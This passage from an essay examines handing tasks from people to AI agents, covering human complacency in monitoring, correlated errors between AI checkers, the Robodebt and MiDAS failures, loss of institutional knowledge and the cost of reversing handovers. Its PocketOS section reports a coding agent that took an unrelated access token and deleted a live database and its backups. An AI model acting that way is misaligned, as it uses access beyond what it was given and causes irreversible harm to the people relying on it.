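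The firm could pay someone to watch the agent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are bad at this job in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, and then ask the operator to make sure the automation is working. But even a highly motivated person can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

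Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer decides faster than a person, or weighs more information, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An automatic system may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because operators who rarely have to step in lose the skill to do so.

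Monitoring gets harder as the agent improves. A checker who reads 100 cases a day would see one error a day if the agent's error rate were 1%, but only one every ten working days if it were 0.1%.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on how people monitor machines. They found that people become complacent mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and novices, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. People who use automated advice also miss problems that the machine doesn't flag, and follow its advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both failures largely to where people direct their attention. Looking away from a reliable machine to do something else is often sensible, which may be why telling people to be careful doesn't help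 much. A firm could give its checkers no other work, but they would then face the boredom that Bainbridge described.

*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) summarises two recent studies that found similar behaviour in AI users. A Wharton School study of "cognitive surrender" found that people tend to accept AI answers with little scrutiny, and become more confident even when the answers are wrong. A study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor found that managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it.

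But people don't always trust machines too much. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than new users did. Complacency seems most likely when the agent is nearly always right and the checker is busy, and a successful handover creates both conditions.

### When the checker is another AI

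An AI checker doesn't get bored, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Two language models can fail on the same cases and even give the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, the firm at least knows that something needs a closer look.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. It covered 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another set, with 349 models and questions that were mostly harder to guess, the figures were 42% and 13%.

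When models made mistakes, those from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another supplier therefore doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. Some of these mistakes may be errors in the answer key, since good models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

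Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. A firm that used a strong model to measure a weaker agent's error rate would therefore probably underestimate it.

Agreement was even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so for 83% of the questions the best model got wrong, another model had the correct answer, but the vote couldn't identify it.

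AI models' forecasting errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters' predictions reduces the expected squared error by only 15% when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, but by 53% when the correlation is 0.2. The comparison with people may exaggerate the problem, though, because two forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will miss by the same amount whatever happens, even if 70% was the best possible forecast.

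A checker can be very useful even if its errors are correlated with the agent's. Suppose the billing firm has a second model decide each of the 10,000 cases separately, and a person looks into every disagreement. The second model is also wrong in 100 cases, including 50 of the 100 that the agent gets wrong, and it gives the same wrong answer as the agent in 87% of those 50. The person then has about 107 cases to examine, 57 of which contain an error by the agent. If she corrects those, and customers and auditors find the usual share of the rest, 0.3% of cases have undetected errors, compared with 0.4% when people did the task.

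If the two models shared 90 errors instead of 50, the result would be 0.55%. The break-even point is about two-thirds. Both figures also depend on having a person who can tell which model is right, since a majority vote would leave the shared errors in place.

### Two governments that removed the checkers

Australia and Michigan each automated decisions about people on benefits, and official investigators later examined what went wrong. Both systems applied fixed rules and were not AI agents, but they took over checks that staff had been making.

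| | Robodebt, Australia | MiDAS, Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| What staff did before | Reviewed about 20,000 files a year | Investigated suspected fraud |
| Full launch | September 2016 | October 2013 |
| Early sign of trouble | Press reports in December 2016 | Appeals backlog, which peaked in April 2015 |
| End of the disputed practice | November 2019 | August 2015 |
| Time from launch to end | 38 months | 22 months |
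| Official error rate | None | 93% of reviewed cases that the computer decided alone |

Robodebt was a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview. Before the scheme, computers compared the income people had declared with tax records, and officers reviewed the files most likely to involve an overpayment. They contacted each person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

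Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services sent people a letter asking them to explain any discrepancy online. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the system spread the income reported by their employer evenly over the period of employment, which was often a whole year. For example, a student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claim benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Her annual income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, so the system would record $500 of undeclared income for every fortnight she claimed benefits.

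In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. At the old pace, officers could have reviewed about 2% of them. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. That implies about 131,000 people had been through it, more than officers used to review in six years.

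The public noticed the errors within about three months. In December 2016 and January 2017, the press carried many reports of false debts, and some people had first heard of theirs from a debt collector. Government lawyers had already warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight.

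Stopping the practice still took almost three more years. The department paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, reported that the system followed the law, and the department resumed using it. An Australian Senate committee recommended another pause that June, but the government didn't adopt the recommendation. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging didn't prove that any debt existed. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier to do because the tribunal didn't publish such decisions.

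The Ombudsman's check failed partly because officials deceived him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled him in 2017, and that another misled colleagues in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. In September 2019 the government's top legal adviser concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and in November the government stopped relying on it alone.

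The government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. These figures don't give an error rate, because the refunds covered every debt based on averaging, even when the person had been overpaid by some amount.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for fraud in unemployment benefits. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the state agency laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency laid off 400 people, a third of its workforce, about a year before MiDAS arrived.

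If MiDAS flagged a case, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. The federal appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) explains that failing to return it, or choosing certain multiple-choice answers, led to a finding of fraud. The claimants' lawsuit alleges that MiDAS sent some questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). MiDAS also spread claimants' wages evenly over three months, much as Robodebt did over longer periods.

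The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (December 2016) reported, more than three years after the launch, that the state had reviewed some of the cases and concluded that 93% of the fraud findings in them were wrong. According to the lawsuit, the state reviewed 22,427 cases.

The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) says that it had examined 14,454 of them by May 2017 and reversed 47.5%. If that rate held for the rest, the agency was wrong in about 34,000 of roughly 50,000 cases in all, or two-thirds. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but by the agency's count, all the cases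 together involved roughly that many people, including those whose cases it confirmed. A reversal also doesn't prove that a claimant was honest. The agency reversed some findings because employers wouldn't supply weekly wage records.

People could appeal, but appeals were slow. In December 2014, the agency told a claimant named Grant Bauserman that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), he protested on time, yet the agency took his tax refund the following June and didn't withdraw its findings until September. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, waited almost 16 months for a correction. He had missed the deadline to appeal because the agency sent its notices to an online account he no longer used.

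A state audit in February 2016 found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges upheld the agency in 21% of other appeals, so a low figure was not in itself unusual. But the backlog of appeals had grown to more than 26,000 cases. The agency's own accounts also showed a warning sign, as its penalty and interest fund grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

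### Was it the speed or the rules?

Income averaging would have produced false debts at any speed. Australian government staff had already used it in 2015, in a manual version of Robodebt. Working slowly didn't expose the problem, because nobody properly evaluated the results before the automated version launched.

Michigan's figures help show how much harm a bad rule can do when people apply it. Of the cases with staff involvement that the agency reviewed, about 34% were reversed because of averaged wages and about 13% for other reasons. Averaged wages therefore accounted for 72% of the reversals in these cases. In another ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the agency's rules required a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't return the questionnaire, even where the computer hadn't decided the whole case. A lawyer for claimants told Metro Times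 that many abusive standards continued after staff took over the decisions in 2015.

Staff in Michigan may have seen different cases, such as those of claimants who had replied, so the error rates of 93% without human involvement and 47.5% with it don't show that human involvement halved the rate.

Yet the bad rules were connected to the removal of staff. When officers investigated a discrepancy and the person didn't reply, they had reason to telephone the employer. Once no officers were available to make that call, the designers needed a rule for cases where the person didn't reply, and both governments chose to count the lack of a reply against the person. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the Australian commissioner called the decision to remove human intervention "a key factor".

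Speed increased the number of people harmed before anyone raised the alarm, and it produced complaints faster than staff could handle them. Michigan's appeals backlog grew, and the claimants allege in their lawsuit that the agency never answered well over 90% of calls about appeals. Australia's department had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries. A fast handover leaves a firm more dependent on complaints and may also overwhelm the people who handle them.

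Robodebt continued after January 2017, even though the department knew about its errors by then. The speed of the launch doesn't explain this, because a slower one would not have made officials more willing to admit the errors. The Royal Commission's recommendations include better ways for frontline staff to report problems, publication of the rules that automated systems use, and an independent body to audit those systems. These measures would help people find errors, but someone in charge would still have to act on them.

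### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, did damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. He told Aquino that he was watching from his computer when it happened.

The agent was working in a test environment when it found that its login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed it to delete anything. The volume had the same name in the test environment and the live one, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. The agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

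Crane found out when he started getting texts that systems were going down. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted about 30 hours and that the data has since been restored. People noticed the error quickly, but too late to prevent the damage. Even a more attentive person could hardly have intervened in nine seconds. A token that couldn't delete live data, a confirmation step, or at least backups stored elsewhere would have prevented the loss.

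The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is one entry in a catalogue of AI incidents. The catalogue doesn't record how many times agents did similar work safely, so it can't show how often they delete databases. It also doesn't record how often people with the same access make the same mistake.

Collections of incidents also over-represent errors that are dramatic and easy to notice. The PocketOS incident became well known because Crane wrote about it, while a wrong refund issued by an agent may never be noticed or recorded. Robodebt and MiDAS are unrepresentative too, because governments rarely hold inquiries into automated systems that work.

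A firm can estimate how many errors it is missing by having two reviewers search the same cases separately. Suppose auditors find 40 errors, an AI reviewer finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The AI found half of the errors the auditors found, so it probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 100. Together the reviewers found 70, leaving about 30 undetected. This works only if the errors that one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other to find. If both tend to miss the same errors, as two similar language models probably would, the estimate is too low.

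## What does an organisation forget when people leave the task?

An auditor can find errors in an agent's refunds only if she knows what a correct refund looks like. At the billing firm, she may have learned this by settling disputes herself or by asking the clerks who did. After a full handover, new auditors can't learn it in either of these ways.

### Where a firm keeps what it knows

A handover affects each part of a firm's institutional memory differently.

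| Where the knowledge is | Example at the billing firm | After the clerks leave |
|---|---|---|
| People | A clerk knows that one hotel chain's "double charges" are usually deposits that it returns within a week | It leaves with her, unless someone thought to ask |
| Records | The refund manual and the files on past disputes | They remain, but go out of date |
| Routines | Clerks take odd cases to the accounts team every Friday | The meetings stop |
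| Tools | The refund form rejects any amount larger than the payment | It still works, but people may forget why the rule exists |

An organisation loses tacit knowledge first because only people hold it. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, adds that people need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions. An instruction to refund "obvious errors" is much less useful once nobody remembers what the clerks considered obvious.

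People mostly pick up this kind of knowledge by working near someone who has it. Ide cites research on a large American company that closed offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers there received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code. When staff take their questions to an AI instead, as they seem to have done at OpenAI and Anthropic, they may get answers faster but have less contact with experienced colleagues.

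### How fast does knowledge fade?

The best-known estimate comes from Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), which studied the hours of labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner. Manufacturers usually need fewer hours per aircraft as they build more of them, but Lockheed's hours rose again after it cut production in the mid-1970s. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 39% of its accumulated experience every year. At that rate, a company that stopped production would have half its experience left after 17 months and 8% after five years.

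Other economists think such estimates are too high. According to an article from the Minneapolis Fed, Kleiner and colleagues found that more detailed data on aircraft manufacturing support simpler explanations for the lost productivity. *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (2007) used original records from the National Archives to re-examine American shipyards of the Second World War, and found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, possibly none. Forgetting is hard to measure partly because a shipyard that switches to a different design will need more hours per ship even if nobody has forgotten anything.

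The 39% figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a firm would lose by handing a task to an agent. These factories also kept producing, so the studies measured how much less efficient they became. The studies don't show what happens when an organisation stops a task altogether and later needs to resume it.

### The material that America forgot how to make

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. The United States made it in the 1980s, closed the production facilities in the 1990s and needed more of it in the 2000s to refurbish the warheads.

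The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the National Nuclear Security Administration had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. It knew this in 2000 and planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material.

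The agency carried out the plan badly. It stopped funding work at the pilot plant after 2003 and resumed it in 2004, but never did as much as it had planned. The new factory opened about a year late. The agency also dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, although a review of its previous warhead programme had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong. In March 2007 it discovered problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the agency spent $69 million dealing with the consequences.

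Only $22 million of that went on solving the production problems. Another $23 million went on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million kept an assembly plant on standby. GAO mostly blames poor management, and notes that the delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the delay to the whole programme. Forgetting made the job risky, but with better management it might still have been finished on time.

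Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the cause of the bad batches in an article that Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* discusses. The original ingredients had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and a modern cleaning process removed it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have told their successors about it. A billing clerk who always processes refunds on Fridays could also be preventing errors without knowing it, if duplicate charges have usually been cancelled automatically by then.

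The agency did recover, and said in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposed plans for new warheads, argues that supporters of those plans used the loss of knowledge to justify them, when the agency only needed to make Fogbank a priority. An organisation can relearn a task, but this may take years longer than a firm with a failing agent can wait.

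### Skills that people stop using

People can also lose a skill while they stay in the job. The most prominent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and doctors who find them in a larger share of patients prevent more cancers.

In late 2021, four colonoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it on randomly chosen days. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the change. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more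 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop is large, but AI may not have caused it. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. Zhou points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per patient didn't change.

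A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
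|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI also hadn't helped those doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it.

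Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the Polish effect could be real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A three-year Japanese study weakens that explanation, because detection without AI held up there even though doctors kept using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026).

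Overall, the evidence that doctors lose skills by using AI is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study, and the Polish researchers said their work was meant to generate hypotheses. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that doctors may simply move their attention to parts of the job that AI doesn't do. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

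All these doctors kept examining patients themselves, though. A clerk whose firm hands every dispute to AI agents gets no practice, so the reassuring results from Norway and Japan may not apply to her.

### Learning a skill with AI

Newcomers who use AI for a task may fail to learn the skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library they didn't know. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

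The developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill they would need to review an agent's code. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six patterns of use. Developers who let the AI write everything took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. But only a handful of people followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves, so the high scorers may just have been keener to learn.

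Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI helps or harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished work.

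This is a particular problem for handovers, because agents are meant to deliver finished work. However, Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could and tested them immediately afterwards. A firm could give newcomers more time and ask them to explain what the agent did.

### Who trains the next experts?

Ide's economic model shows how a firm's savings on junior staff could leave the next generation with less expertise. In the model, people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. An expert needs novices or machines to do routine work, and a novice who works beside an expert becomes equally skilled.

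Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert who runs a project needs four novices. The best 25 experts hire all the novices and pass on their skills. AI then takes over half the routine work, so a project needs only two novices. Fifty experts can now run projects, output rises, and every novice still has a job. But half the novices now learn from experts ranked 26th to 50th, so they will be less skilled when they become experts.

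The novices would pay to work with the best experts, but in the model they have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings. They can offer only their labour, which the AI has made less necessary. The loss disappears if AI also lets each of the best experts run two projects at once, because those 25 experts then need all 100 novices again. Ide thinks early evidence on AI fits the first case better, though he calls it preliminary.

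The model assumes that every expert's project still needs more than one novice. If agents took over all the routine work, no novice would learn on the job, and firms would have to pay for training that brought them no immediate benefit. They might be reluctant, since a trained expert can leave for a rival.

Firms appear to be hiring fewer juniors. Ide cites five studies from 2024 to 2026 in which young workers did worse than older ones in occupations more exposed to AI. One of them, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025), used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall since late 2022 in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Ide also mentions anecdotal reports of graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, as his model predicts.

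Economists disagree about the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm. That removes the effect of anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally, but a firm short of money may cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. In October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole. This is consistent with a fall among one small group, but it is evidence against a general collapse in hiring.

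The fall could also be temporary. Ide cites a model by Friebel and colleagues in which AI leads firms to freeze hiring while they adjust the balance of junior and senior staff. AT&T's telephone exchanges likewise stopped hiring permanent operators before they switched to dial. But the dial system didn't need a new generation of switchboard operators to supervise it, while AI agents may need expert supervision for a long time.

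### Could agents remember better than people?

People are unreliable keepers of knowledge because they retire, forget and explain things badly. The Fogbank workers left few records, but an agent can log every file it opens and every action it takes. To hand over disputes, the billing firm must also write down rules that its clerks had only told each other. Once those rules are in the agent's instructions, the agent will follow the advice about the hotel chain at any hour, even after every clerk has left.

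This is an advantage, and some organisations already work hard to keep knowledge without relying on particular people. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), for example, describes a division that preserves and shares knowledge from its nuclear weapons programmes. A good log would also have helped with Fogbank, if it had included a chemical analysis of the ingredients.

But a log shows what the agent did, which may not be what the firm needs to know. If the clerks never mentioned the hotel chain, the agent will repeat the same mistake in all 10,000 decisions it records. The firm also rents the agent, so the supplier can replace the model. When that happens, the firm keeps its instructions and logs, but the new model may interpret them differently.

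If agents already supplied the knowledge a task requires, it shouldn't matter much who directs them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides a test of this, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task and judged whether the session succeeded. A session counted as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests.

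| | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions that users gave up on before any code was written | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone else) |

These comparisons control for the type and value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Knowledge of the task therefore still seems to matter, especially when something goes wrong. Knowing how to program matters less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations had verified success, compared with 29% for everyone else. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which rules a program must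 enforce, and notices when it mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month.

Most of the benefit came from being competent rather than outstanding, so the billing firm might not need to keep its most experienced clerks, but it would need someone with a working knowledge of disputes. The accountant presumably learned her rules by doing accounts. The study measures what people can do with knowledge they already have, so it can't show where the next accountant will get that knowledge.

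Some of the gap may come from how Anthropic measured expertise. Claude looked for precise directions and for users who corrected it, and users may look more expert when a session is going well. The study also left out agents that run without a person in the conversation, where a complete handover would appear. Anthropic says that if the advantage of expertise shrinks over time, that would suggest models are starting to supply the judgement themselves.

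### What an abrupt handover adds

A slow handover gives the firm more chances to find out what its staff know while they are still there.

Suppose the billing firm's clerks know how to handle 20 unusual kinds of dispute that aren't in the manual, and each comes up about once a year on average. If the clerks stay for a month after the agent starts, only one or two of the 20 are likely to come up. If they stay for a year, about 13 will, and in two years about 17. Each time the agent gets one wrong, a clerk can explain why and the firm can add the answer to the agent's instructions. If the firm switches overnight, it has no clerk to ask about any of the 20.

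If the firm instead asks the clerks to write down everything they know before they leave, they will probably leave things out. They don't know which of their habits matter, just as the Fogbank workers didn't, and people about to lose their jobs have little reason to be thorough. An agent's early mistakes are a better guide to what is missing, but only if the firm notices them.

An abrupt cutover can follow long preparation, as it did at AT&T, which planned for years. But a firm can start using an AI agent after much less preparation, so it would have to choose to wait.

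A slow handover also loses knowledge if nobody uses the time to record it. The nuclear agency had years to interview its Fogbank experts before they retired. Clerks who handle fewer and fewer disputes may get worse at them, and the best may leave early for a job with better prospects. If an abrupt handover fails within a few months, the firm can try to rehire clerks who still remember the work.

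## Can a handover be staged or reversed?

Even if the clerks remember the work, a firm may not want to rehire them. It has already paid to connect the agent and would have to pay again to recruit and manage a team. The firm may therefore keep an agent that turns out slightly worse than people.

### Why the way back starts further down

Economists use the term hysteresis when the point at which a firm reverses a decision differs from the point at which it made it. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) gives the standard model, in which a firm decides whether to enter or leave a market where the price moves at random, and can't recover what it spends on either. Suppose a product costs $1 a unit to make, entry costs $4 per unit of yearly output, leaving is free, the interest rate is 2.5% and the price typically moves by 10% a year. The firm enters when the price reaches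 about $1.47 and leaves only when it falls to about $0.77. If prices never moved, the two points would be $1.10 and $1.00. The gap is so wide because a low price may recover, and a firm that has left would have to pay to enter again.

The same reasoning applies to the billing firm, which handles 12,000 disputes a year. Let K be the cost of handing the work to the agent and L the cost of taking it back, both divided by the number of disputes a year. Let *r* be the interest rate and σ the amount by which the agent's saving per case typically changes in a year. If the saving is as likely to rise as to fall, and moves by dollar amounts instead of percentages, a simplified version of Dixit's model has a short solution. The firm hands over when the saving reaches *r*(K − L)/2 + *h* and goes back when it falls to *r*(K − L)/2 − *h*, where *h* solves

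*h* − tanh(β*h*)/β = *r*(K + L)/2, with β = √(2*r*)/σ.

The table uses an interest rate of 10% and a typical change of $1 a case.

| Cost of handing over | Cost of going back | Firm hands over once the agent is cheaper by | Firm goes back once the agent is dearer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $0.93 a case | $0.93 a case |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | $2.18 a case | $2.18 a case |
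| $60,000 | $240,000 | $2.51 a case | $4.01 a case |

In the third row, the firm hands over when the agent's error rate falls to 8.8% and takes the work back only if it rises above 13.2%. In between, it keeps whichever arrangement it has, so two identical firms could sensibly make opposite choices about the same agent. In the second row, cutting both costs by 90% narrows the gap by only 57%, which agrees with Dixit's finding that hysteresis is significant even when sunk costs are small.

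The last row shows what might happen after an abrupt handover, once the clerks have found other jobs. The firm would not rebuild its team until the agent's error rate reached 15%. A firm that foresaw this would also wait slightly longer before handing over.

These numbers depend on how the agent's performance changes. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* confirms for a broader class of models that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs grow, but finds that the effect of greater volatility depends on the kind of uncertainty. It also finds that more persistent shocks make well-established firms more likely to leave. Similarly, a firm has more reason to return a task to people if the agent's fault looks permanent than if the next model seems likely to fix it.

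If AI keeps getting cheaper and better, firms might never have a reason to reverse a handover. Banerjee and colleagues prove that once using only AI is the cheapest arrangement, it stays the cheapest, provided that switching costs are negligible, human costs stay fixed and AI costs never rise. In that model, a firm would go back to using people only if it had misjudged the agent. Misjudgement seems to explain the two best-known reversals.

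### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched an AI assistant for customer service in early 2024. According to CX Dive, the assistant handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). Finextra reports that natural attrition reduced the company's workforce from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted to reduce it to 2,000.

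In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a pilot in which staff log in remotely when they want to work, "in an Uber-type of setup".

Klarna doesn't seem to have taken the assistant's work back, though many people took the supposed reversal as proof that the handover had failed. A spokesperson told CX Dive during the pilot that the assistant still handled two-thirds of enquiries, that response times had improved by 82% since the launch, and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* says that by early 2026 Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents. This is Klarna's own estimate, reported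 by an analyst's site, but it suggests that the AI's role grew after the supposed reversal.

Klarna had also never removed people completely. It was still outsourcing work to "the few thousand human agents" whom Siemiatkowski hoped to replace with the new recruits. If that means 3,000 people, the assistant was handling two-thirds of the chats but only about 19% of the work (700 out of 3,700). The comparison is rough, because the outsourced agents may also have answered phone calls, but it looks as if the assistant took the quick questions and left the slow ones to people. In reversing course, Klarna improved customers' access to a person. It published no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much quality had fallen or whether the new staff improved it.

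Commonwealth Bank of Australia did reverse its decision, though at a much earlier stage. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, and let the staff choose whether to keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

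The bank could do this cheaply because it changed its mind within weeks, before it reached the last row of the table. It had misjudged how much work remained, and a better test of the voice bot would not have revealed that error. The people answering the phones knew they were busy, and a union gave them a way to make the bank listen. When a firm hands work from an outside contractor to an agent, there may be nobody who both knows about such a problem and can make the firm listen.

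### What 500 patients can show

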